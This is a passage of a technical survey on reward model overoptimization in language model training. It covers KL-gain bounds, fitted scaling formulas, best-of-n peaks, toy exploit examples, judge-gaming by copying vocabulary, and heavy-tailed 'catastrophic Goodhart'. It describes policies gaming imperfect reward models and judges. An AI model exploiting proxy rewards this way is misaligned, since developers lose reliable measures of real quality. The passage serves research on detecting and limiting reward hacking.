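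Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the bound with an exact expression. For any reward distribution, the gain from an optimally tilted policy at temperature β equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the starting and tilted policies, one in each direction. They write that this "disproves" the square-root scaling. That is too strong, because the scaling is exact for Gaussian rewards, where each divergence K is σ²/(2β²) and the gain is therefore σ²/β = σ√(2K). For other distributions, the scaling is an approximation.

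Their result is also useful because it can be rewritten as a covariance over the starting policy's own responses:

gain in r′ = Cov( r′, exp(r/β) / average of exp(r/β) )

Here r is the reward being optimized and r′ is the reward used for evaluation. Before any training, a developer can sample responses, score them and calculate the best gain available at each temperature. Fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough in the tests, though low temperatures needed more. The method cannot predict the effects of very strong optimization, because reweighting N samples never gives an estimated divergence above log N, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples. If r′ were the true reward, the method could in principle also predict a fall in true reward. That would require accurate true scores for the few responses with the highest proxy rewards, since those carry nearly all the weight.

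### Two formulas for the gold reward

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues started with a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They optimized it against proxies of different sizes using best-of-n and PPO, usually without a KL penalty. They shifted all rewards so that the starting policy's average was zero, scaled the gold rewards to a variance of one, and plotted the results against d, the square root of the KL divergence.

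The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, but the shapes of the curves differed. Each fitted formula has two constants, α and β. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. This β is unrelated to temperature. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the position of the peak, and from that its height.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
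|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d·(α − β·d) | d·(α − β·log d) |
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that of the peak | 7.4 times that of the peak |

Under best-of-n, gold reward reaches its maximum at d = α/(2β). One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum reward itself.

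The predicted peak is far more sensitive to errors in β under the reinforcement learning formula than under the best-of-n formula. Suppose α is three times β, and a developer underestimates β by 10%. The predicted KL divergence at the peak rises by 23% for best-of-n, but nearly doubles for reinforcement learning, from 55 to 106 nats. A curve that fits early measurements well can therefore give a poor estimate of where the gold reward will peak.

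The best-of-n formula passed the stricter test of predicting results in advance, up to n = 60,000. This was 60 times the largest n in the earlier data, although d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and compared its predictions with the rest, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula. A version with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at d = 0, extrapolated substantially worse. A version with an adjustable power of d needed a third constant, and its best fits used small powers, which behave much like the logarithm.

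These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 responses, with a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold reward fell to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The formulas can help a developer choose n for a whole workload, but they do not predict whether a larger n will improve the answer to a particular question.

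### What changed the curves

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. Under best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size and let only β vary. A developer with measurements from several small reward models could therefore estimate the peak for a larger one. Two proxies below 3 million parameters had near-chance accuracy and did not fit the trend, so Gao and colleagues left them out.

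They also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, but they found only weak evidence for this.

Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The result held with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters, but it rests on only two policy sizes.

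A KL penalty acted like early stopping. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at any given divergence. It did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why. On this evidence, developers who already stop training at a chosen divergence have little reason to expect a further benefit from the penalty.

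The reinforcement learning formula also gives a prediction for RLHF in several rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons each time. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the distances add up, and α and β stay the same. The total gold reward is then

k · (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)) = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k)

Extra rounds therefore add β·d·log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69·β·d, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. Gao and colleagues did not test this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work by Wolf and others that agrees qualitatively. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed overoptimization, but the gains shrank with each round.

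### Comparing the Gaussian model with the measurements

The early rise broadly matches the Gaussian model, in which gold reward is linear in d, with slope √2·ρ for an exact tilt and slightly less for best-of-n. Since Gao and colleagues scaled the gold variance to one, a perfect proxy would have α = 1.41 and β = 0, and a proxy with equal signal and noise would have α = 1. They interpret their own fits similarly, using the difference between the proxy's slope and α to measure how much of the apparent gain is selection for noise.

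The gold variance includes differences between prompts, but best-of-n can only choose among responses to the same prompt. A low α could therefore mean that those responses differ little in quality, even if the proxy ranks them well.

Near the starting point, the square-root bound prevents any policy from gaining much more than 1.41·d, but the reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope there. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula exceeds this bound when the KL divergence is below about 0.04 nats. The error is harmless for planning a full training run, but it shows that the formula is only a summary of the data.

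The Gaussian model does not predict the later fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks the model's assumptions or some other kind of error is involved.

Mroueh derives a bound on the gold reward that can decline with harder optimization. The bound is the square-root gain minus a multiple of the divergence that optimizing the true reward would produce, so it resembles the best-of-n formula. The derivation assumes that the proxy's overestimates grow at least in proportion to that divergence. With independent Gaussian noise, the overestimates grow as 1/temperature and the divergence as 1/temperature², so this assumption fails at low enough temperatures. The bound shows that overestimates growing this fast would limit the gold reward, but not that they will occur.

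The model also ranks the two optimization methods incorrectly. In theory, an exact tilt achieves the largest possible gain for its divergence, and best-of-n gets at least 90% of that gain when rewards are Gaussian. Reinforcement learning should therefore be slightly better at the same divergence. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) also makes the point that the effect of a given divergence depends on the optimization method.

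A policy can diverge further from the starting policy without earning more reward. For example, if it learns to begin every response with a phrase that the starting policy used 5% of the time, the divergence rises by 3 nats, but the reward need not change. Best-of-n mostly avoids this because it changes the policy only by selecting on reward.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model avoiding harmful responses and a 1-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, stayed on or near the calculated limit. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares responses within a group, gained much less at every divergence, even in the best runs from an extensive search over settings. The evaluation used the same reward that the algorithms were optimizing, so errors in a proxy cannot explain the difference. The bound held, but PPO and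 GRPO did not reach the optimal policy, as reinforcement learning had been assumed to do.

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold at first and later reached a higher gold peak. A KL divergence that was safe for best-of-n is not a reliable limit for PPO, or the reverse.

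Best-of-n is also impractical at large divergences. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses per prompt to match that. But at modest n, it can be very competitive with reinforcement learning. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-4 significantly improved human preference ratings, and best-of-64 beat the reinforcement learning model. OpenAI notes that best-of-64 had the advantage of visiting many more websites.

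The last mismatch, in the proxy reward, is surprising because the Gaussian theory ought to describe that reward best. Gao and colleagues could not fit the proxy scores satisfactorily. The scores seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d at large divergences, but a straight line fitted poorly under best-of-n because the curve bent slightly downward. Other fits underestimated the proxy reward when extended to larger divergences.

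For best-of-n, such a curve depends only on the distribution of proxy scores among the starting policy's responses, so explaining it requires no theory of learning. Gaussian scores would bend it very slightly upward. A downward bend suggests that very high scores were rarer than in a Gaussian distribution, or that the KL formula overstated the divergence on prompts with few distinct answers. Developers can avoid the problem by measuring the proxy curve directly from a large pool of samples.

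### Training without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether the same curves appear with DPO and similar methods, known as direct alignment algorithms. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset.

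As divergence increased, performance rose and then fell for all three methods. When the constraint was loose, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two.

Model size had a large effect. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point under the same constraints and overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust. In direct alignment the policy also acts as the reward model, so this result may reflect what Gao and colleagues saw when they enlarged the proxy, even though it seems to contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters.

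Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support using the square root of the divergence, but they cannot show which of these two formulas is right. Both must break down at large enough divergences, because they decrease without limit and a win rate cannot drop below zero.

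*RePO* (2025) departs further from the original setting because its method uses no reference policy and so has no KL divergence to measure. The paper instead uses the average reward margin between preferred and rejected responses during training, fits the formula to GPT-4 win rates, and again reports an accurate match. The formula's success with such a different quantity on the horizontal axis suggests that it can describe many curves that rise and then fall. If so, a good fit is weak evidence for any particular explanation of those curves.

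### Newer models and the missing human test

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and more recent proxies, but mainly to study the number of comparisons. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied optimization itself with a newer kind of reward model. Their proxies were Qwen3 language models that read two stories and chose the better one, some immediately and others after writing out their reasoning. The policies, also Qwen3 models, generated new pairs of stories throughout training and learned from the proxies' choices through DPO. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, then compared the policies' stories, and each policy received an Elo rating based on those comparisons.

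Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best judge among those that answered immediately was the largest, with 14 billion parameters. This is consistent with the earlier results on proxy size. Among the judges that reasoned before answering, however, one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 14 billion.

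The reasoning judges were more accurate than the other judges on fixed pairs of stories, but policies trained with them reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. These policies also lost more after the peak, falling by an average of 130 Elo points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

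The effect of policy size was again mixed. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked at around step 460, near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. However, Gao and colleagues compared peaks by divergence rather than by training steps, and a larger policy might reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

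Raychev and colleagues generally got higher gold ratings by weakening the KL constraint, although a DPO β of 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The peak gold rating was 357 at the strongest setting (β = 0.1, with a recorded divergence of about 0.06 nats) and 1,122 at the weakest (β = 0.002, about 0.89 nats). These divergences are far below the 10 nats that OpenAI reported for reinforcement learning, so the lack of a downturn is not strong evidence against one at higher divergences. The recorded values had also been smoothed, so they are unsuitable for testing the square-root law.

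At least one obvious problem did not show up in the gold ratings. In one highly rated setting, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also used a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from the two kinds of judge. It chose those from the immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm that these judges had an advantage.

None of these 2026 experiments asked people to rate the optimized responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the reward they were optimizing, Raychev and colleagues used learned judges, and Aouad and colleagues left human preferences and policy training to future work. Several generations of models support the square-root rise, but the height and position of the peak under human judgment are much less certain.

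## Choosing when to stop optimizing

In the Gaussian model of reward plus independent noise, more optimization always raises the true reward, so there is never a reason to stop. But gold rewards measured on language models fall with enough optimization, which means the Gaussian model leaves something out.

Best-of-n shows what is missing. Rank the starting policy's responses by proxy reward, and let g(u) be the average true reward of responses at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The percentile of the best of n responses has density n·u^(n−1), so its expected true reward is

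f(n) = ∫ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

As n grows, the weight moves toward u = 1, so if g increases over the whole range of u, f increases with n. True reward can fall only if responses at some higher percentile are worse on average than responses at a lower one, which never happens in the Gaussian model.

### Three ways to produce a fall

A proxy can omit something valuable that competes for resources with what it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommendation system whose true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. To represent limited attention and screen space, the sum of the squares of these four quantities is capped at 100. The designers optimize only the first two, which are easier to measure.

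Suppose the system starts with 1 unit of each measured quality and 7 of each omitted one, for a true utility of 16. Shifting resources evenly toward the measured qualities raises true utility to 20, when all four qualities reach 5. After that, each further unit of revenue or engagement requires giving up more than one unit of diversity or well-being. If no quality can go below zero, the proxy's optimum has 7.07 units of each measured quality and none of the others. The proxy has then risen from 2 to 14.1, but true utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

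Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an optimizer that converges always drives the omitted qualities to their minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured quality. They also show when the damage is unbounded, provided the omitted qualities can fall far enough. Roughly, as resources shift to the measured qualities, further gains must require more resources or add less value. If the resource limit applied to the plain sum of the four qualities, giving up one unit of well-being would add exactly one unit of revenue, and the total would not change.

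This model has no language model, sampling or noise, but its behavior resembles what happened when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for factual consistency and the policy began to leave out numbers. The model predicts where optimization ends up. Where the peak falls depends on the starting point, and a system that began with 5 units of everything would lose utility from the first step.

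Another candidate is a proxy that scores familiar features correctly and unfamiliar ones arbitrarily. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) analyses a case in which each response is a list of Gaussian features, and the true and proxy rewards are both weighted sums of those features. The proxy has the correct weights on the familiar features, but it also puts weight on unfamiliar features that have no effect on true reward.

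Surprisingly, this does not make true reward fall. If the two kinds of feature are uncorrelated, the unfamiliar ones act like the independent noise in the earlier Gaussian model, so best-of-n achieves the same fraction of the best available gain at every n. Adding a correlation does not create a peak either. When two quantities are jointly Gaussian, the average of one given the other is a linear function of the other, so true reward either rises at every n or falls at every n.

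A peak does appear if the unfamiliar feature becomes harmful in large amounts. Let x and w be independent standard normal numbers, with a proxy of x + w and a true reward of x − c·w². For instance, w might be a response's departure from the usual length, which the reward model credits and people tolerate only in moderation. The average true reward at proxy score p is then

p/2 − c·p²/4 − c/2

which peaks at p = 1/c. With c = 0.25, the best n is about 300. With c = 0.125, it is in the tens of millions.

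The third way needs only one rare response with a spuriously high score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is 60% true reward and 40% a spurious feature, which the exploit has a lot of. The proxy looks sound on ordinary samples because it ranks the two common answers correctly and correlates positively with true reward. Gans shows that exponential tilting at a low enough temperature nearly always produces the exploit, so the average true reward falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

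Under best-of-n, the expected true reward is 0.4 + 0.5·0.98ⁿ − 0.3·0.49ⁿ. As n grows, the last term shrinks quickly because the mediocre answer becomes much less likely to be selected, while the middle term shrinks slowly as the chance of drawing the exploit increases.

| n | Chance of returning the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
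| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

True reward peaks at n = 4 and is below its starting value from n = 19 onward. The proxy shows almost no sign of this decline, rising by only 0.02 while true reward falls by nearly half.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so these true rewards would be the same if the exploit scored 100. Exponential tilting also depends on the size of the exploit's lead. True reward drops below its starting value only at temperatures under about 0.008 when the exploit scores 0.64, but this threshold rises to about 0.21 when the exploit scores 1. A large but rare error is therefore no worse than a small one for best-of-n, but much worse for KL-penalized training.

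### Why there is usually one turning point

When best-of-n uses an imperfect proxy, true reward can rise and then fall as n grows, or it can fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows both patterns by calculating exact results for five possible outputs and two faulty proxies. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, and true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at n = 8 before falling toward 0.1. The other overrates a worthless output that already makes up half of all responses, and true reward falls immediately, to 0.18 at n = 2.

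The main theorem of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) is that, as optimization increases, expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem applies to best-of-n, exponential tilting and best-of-Poisson, a variant the paper introduces that draws a random number of responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

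For best-of-n, f(n) is the average of g(u) with weights n·u^(n−1). Averaging with these weights is variation diminishing, which means that f(n) crosses any level L at most as many times as g(u) does as u goes from 0 to 1. If g rises and then falls, it crosses each level at most twice, first upward and then downward. The same is true of f(n), so it has at most one peak.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but this is too broad because their proof applies the crossing argument to a function that changes with n, and the argument does not hold for such a function. For example, if g(u) = 1 + sin(log(−log u)), true reward under best-of-n peaks again every time n grows by a factor of about 535. The theorem's conclusion holds if g changes direction at most once. A reward model with two separate defects, one appearing at n = 50 and the other at n = 5,000,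 could produce two peaks.

If the curve turns at most once, two quantities determine its shape. The covariance between true reward and log u over the starting policy's responses gives the curve's direction at n = 1, and the slope of g at the highest proxy scores gives its direction at large n.

| Shape | Covariance of true reward with log u | Slope of g at the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Positive | Rising |
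| Improvement, then decline (reward hacking) | Positive | Falling |
| Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") | Negative | Rising |
| Steady decline | Negative | Falling |

The paper uses the slope of g at the lowest scores in place of the covariance, and this test fails on the paper's own toy example. In that example, g(u) is proportional to u¹²·(1 − u), which is flat at the lowest scores and falling at the highest, so the published conditions imply that true reward declines immediately. It instead rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 at n = 80.

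A developer can estimate the covariance from gold scores for a modest number of ordinary responses. The slope at the top is harder to estimate because it requires gold scores for the rare responses that would be selected only when n is large.

### Finding the peak from gold scores

Raising n slightly takes weight from responses below percentile e^(−1/n) and gives it to those above. The dividing line is the 90th percentile at n = 10 and the 99th at n = 100. At the peak, the true reward gained above the line equals the true reward lost below it:

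∫ g(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method for solving this equation. The developer samples responses, scores each with both the proxy and a gold reward, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and searches numerically for the n that makes the sum zero. Similar equations determine the average number of draws for best-of-Poisson and the temperature for soft best-of-n, which picks one of n responses at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with score.

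The method needs a gold score for every response in the calibration set. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge or a reward model that takes too much compute to run in deployment. With these scores, practitioners can also estimate the whole curve f(n) directly and find its maximum. This gives the same answer without assuming that the curve changes direction only once, and it would reveal a second peak if the data covered large enough values of n.

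The first language-model experiment used 60,000 summaries that a small Pythia model wrote of one Reddit post. A reward model's scores served as the true reward. The proxy agreed with these scores except that it reversed the order of the top responses, between 5% and 20% of the total. As n grew, the true reward from best-of-n rose and then fell, as the design guaranteed. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at the best temperature scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50.

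The second experiment is more informative because the fall was not built into its design. It followed Coste and colleagues' set-up and used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the gold model. The experimenters trained 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either none or a quarter of the labels flipped, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

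Reward hacking was worse with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. Some proxies lowered the gold reward from the first extra draw, so n = 1 was best. Developers therefore cannot assume that a small amount of optimization is safe, even when they build every proxy the same way. In a few runs, the gold reward fell or stayed level and then rose at large n. In runs where the gold reward peaked, soft best-of-n reached about the same height and then stayed nearly level as n increased.

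The experiment had about 10 million gold scores to work with. That is affordable with a gold model and impossible with human annotators.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues try to remove the fall so that the choice of n matters less. Their method, called caution, is a form of pessimism that needs no ensemble. They take the internal features that the reward model computes for a response and train a small second network to reproduce them, using only typical responses from the policy. This network predicts well on responses like those it has seen and badly on others. Its squared error therefore measures how unfamiliar a response is, and best-of-n selects on

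proxy reward − λ · prediction error

Training the second network takes prompts but no labels, and computing the penalty costs about as much as scoring the response.

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and an OpenAssistant reward model as the proxy. True reward was whether the final answer was correct. The second network was trained only on responses to training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

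| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Proxy reward and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at n = 512 and by 3.3 points when each method is measured at its best n. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, which compare caution's peak accuracy with the proxy's peak and final accuracy, respectively. They also describe the improvement as monotonic in n, but accuracy with caution fell by 1.5 points after its peak.

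As the bottom row shows, choosing the most familiar response without any reward model did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding odd responses in general, including ones that ignore the required answer format. In one case, a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line ranked first out of 1,000 responses under the proxy and 996th after the penalty was applied. Preferring familiar responses could do harm on open-ended requests, where the best answer may be unusual, but the experiments did not cover such requests.

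The penalty's strength also needs tuning. With both scores on a common scale, a penalty weight of 0.2 gave 72.5% accuracy at n = 512, while a weight of 0.8 gave 81.0%. A larger second network reproduced the features more accurately but led to worse answers, apparently because it also learned to predict unfamiliar responses. When the target features came from a random network, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

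In the linear Gaussian model, the response chosen with caution falls short of the best of the n responses by less than a fixed amount, while the shortfall under plain best-of-n grows with n. This theorem supports penalizing unfamiliar features, but it does not explain the drop from 79.3% to 71.5%, because true reward never falls in that model, even without caution.

### When best-of-n must get worse

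Low average error in the reward model does not rule out a fall in true reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) assumes that the developer knows only ε, the proxy's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses. A response with probability 1/n can be overrated by as much as ε·√n without raising the root-mean-square error above ε, because its squared error, ε²·n, has a weight of only 1/n in the average. Best-of-n has about a 63% chance of drawing such a response at least once.

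With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the possible overrating is 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.5 at n = 100. In the least favourable problem consistent with ε, the loss grows in proportion to √n until it reaches the limits of the scale. But a proxy that ranks every response correctly never causes true reward to fall, however large its numerical error.

Drawing too few responses is also a risk, because there may be no good one among them. Huang and colleagues measure how accessible good responses are by a coverage number C, the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over responses from a good policy π*, where π₀ is the starting policy. If π* always gives the same response, and π₀ gives it 2% of the time, C is 50. They prove that for any selection method there is a problem on which it loses at least ¼·√C·ε compared with π*. For C = 50 and ε = 0.05, that is about 0.09. Best-of-n can match this limit, up to constants,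 if n is well chosen and no response is much more likely under π* than under π₀. If only the average ratio C is known to be small, best-of-n can do worse than the limit at every n.

Their replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the policy's own coverage number, the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over its responses. This amounts to a chi-squared penalty, and its solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, r(y) − m) / η

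where η sets the strength of the penalty and m makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's weight grows in a straight line with its score, where exponential tilting would multiply it. The algorithm draws n responses and uses rejection sampling, accepting each with a probability that depends on this weight. More draws bring the result closer to the target policy and never push it beyond, so a large n does no harm.

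In the three-output example, the best η gives a true reward of 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best exponential tilt and 0.844 for the best n. An η close to zero still selects the exploit. The developer now has to choose η instead of n, and finding a good η also requires information about true reward.

Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K under best-of-n rose and then declined as n increased, while accuracy under their method did not decline. They report that their method also reached a higher peak in several cases. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative because it penalizes all unlikely responses equally. They note that for most policies and reward models, it struggled to beat best-of-n at a well-chosen n.

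### Measuring where to stop

If the reward model ranks ordinary responses well but overrates a few rare ones, a developer can predict that true reward will rise and then fall with more optimization. The location of the peak depends on details that ordinary validation hardly measures. In Gans's example, making the exploit ten times rarer moves the peak only from n = 4 to n = 8, but it moves the point where best-of-n becomes worse than no selection from n = 19 to about n = 180. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one exploit, a developer would need about 150 random gold-labelled responses if exploits make up 2% of responses, and about 1,500 if they make up 0.2%.

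Labelling the responses that optimization selects is more efficient. A developer can draw 512 responses to each of 400 prompts, find the response that the proxy scores highest at each of six values of n, and have only those responses judged, which takes at most 2,400 judgements. For a success rate near 80%, the standard error at each n is about 2 percentage points, small enough to detect the 7.7-point fall on GSM8K but not a fall of 1 or 2 points. The formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted can help interpolate between the measured values.

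The judgements must come from something other than the score being optimized. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while precision at identifying defects did not change. If a gold model misses the same flaws as the proxy, the peak would appear too late or not at all. In reinforcement learning, the developer has to judge saved checkpoints from the run itself, because a peak found with best-of-n occurs at a different KL divergence.

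The stopping point need not be exact. In the three-output example, every n from 2 to 10 comes within 0.04 of the highest true reward, while n = 100 falls 0.38 short. When the measurements cannot distinguish between two values of n, the smaller one is the better choice, and it also takes less compute.

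## Relying on a KL limit to contain reward-model error

A developer who cannot locate the peak in true reward can instead limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, by penalizing KL divergence or capping it. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty acts much like early stopping. The developer hopes that a policy near its starting point will mostly give responses that the reward model scores accurately.

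A KL limit does not rule out any particular response, though. If the starting policy gives a response with probability p, always returning that response requires a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats. The exploit in the three-output example started at 2%, so a limit of about 3.9 nats lets the policy return it every time. A policy can also return a much rarer response a fraction α of the time, which requires roughly α·log(α/p) nats and can be tiny if α is small. Whether this raises the average score much depends on how high the rarest scores are.

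### Heavy and light tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed and Gaussians are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies reach any average score at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Suppose P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it from 1/t² to 10/t, leaving relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. This adds at least about 10 to the average, because a fraction 10/t of responses now score above t. Here it adds nearly 20, because scores above t average 2t. The divergence is

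KL = (10/t)·log(10t) + (1 − 10/t)·log( (1 − 10/t) / (1 − 1/t²) )

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, before and after | Increase in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million → 1% | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion → 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |

If true reward is Gaussian, the square-root bound limits its change to 0.41 standard deviations in the first row and 0.017 in the second, so nearly all of the proxy gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

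The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With heavy-tailed scores, the exponential tilt has no finite normalizing constant, so the penalized problem has no best policy. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, reward and divergence would probably both grow, which might still improve true reward. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget, because a policy that has reached the limit can still raise the proxy by making rare hacks more extreme while ordinary quality falls.

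Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result if they are independent of true reward. Write the proxy as V + X, where V is true reward and X is error. The tilt then splits into two factors:

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

Independence means the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The policy's average true reward is therefore the same as it would be with a perfect reward model at the same temperature. If true reward has no upper limit, this average rises without limit as β falls, as Kwa and colleagues prove.

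The cancellation requires exp(X/β) to have a finite average at every temperature β. If the error X has P(X > x) = e^(−x), this average is infinite when β ≤ 1, even though X counts as light-tailed under the paper's definition. The result holds for errors whose tails fall faster than any exponential, such as Gaussian errors.

Tails matter in the same way for a policy that picks at random among responses scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error, so average true reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n up to n = 65,536. True reward kept rising with Gaussian error, but with lognormal or Student-t error it usually peaked at an n of about 100 to 1,000 and then declined. Independent noise can therefore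 produce a peak if its tail is heavy.

They then trained Pythia 1B with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and created the proxy reward by adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty toward a target of 0.5, but the model still began filling its responses with "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. This shows that a KL penalty can fail in a real training run, although the experimenters built the heavy tail into the reward themselves. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

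### The tails of two reward models

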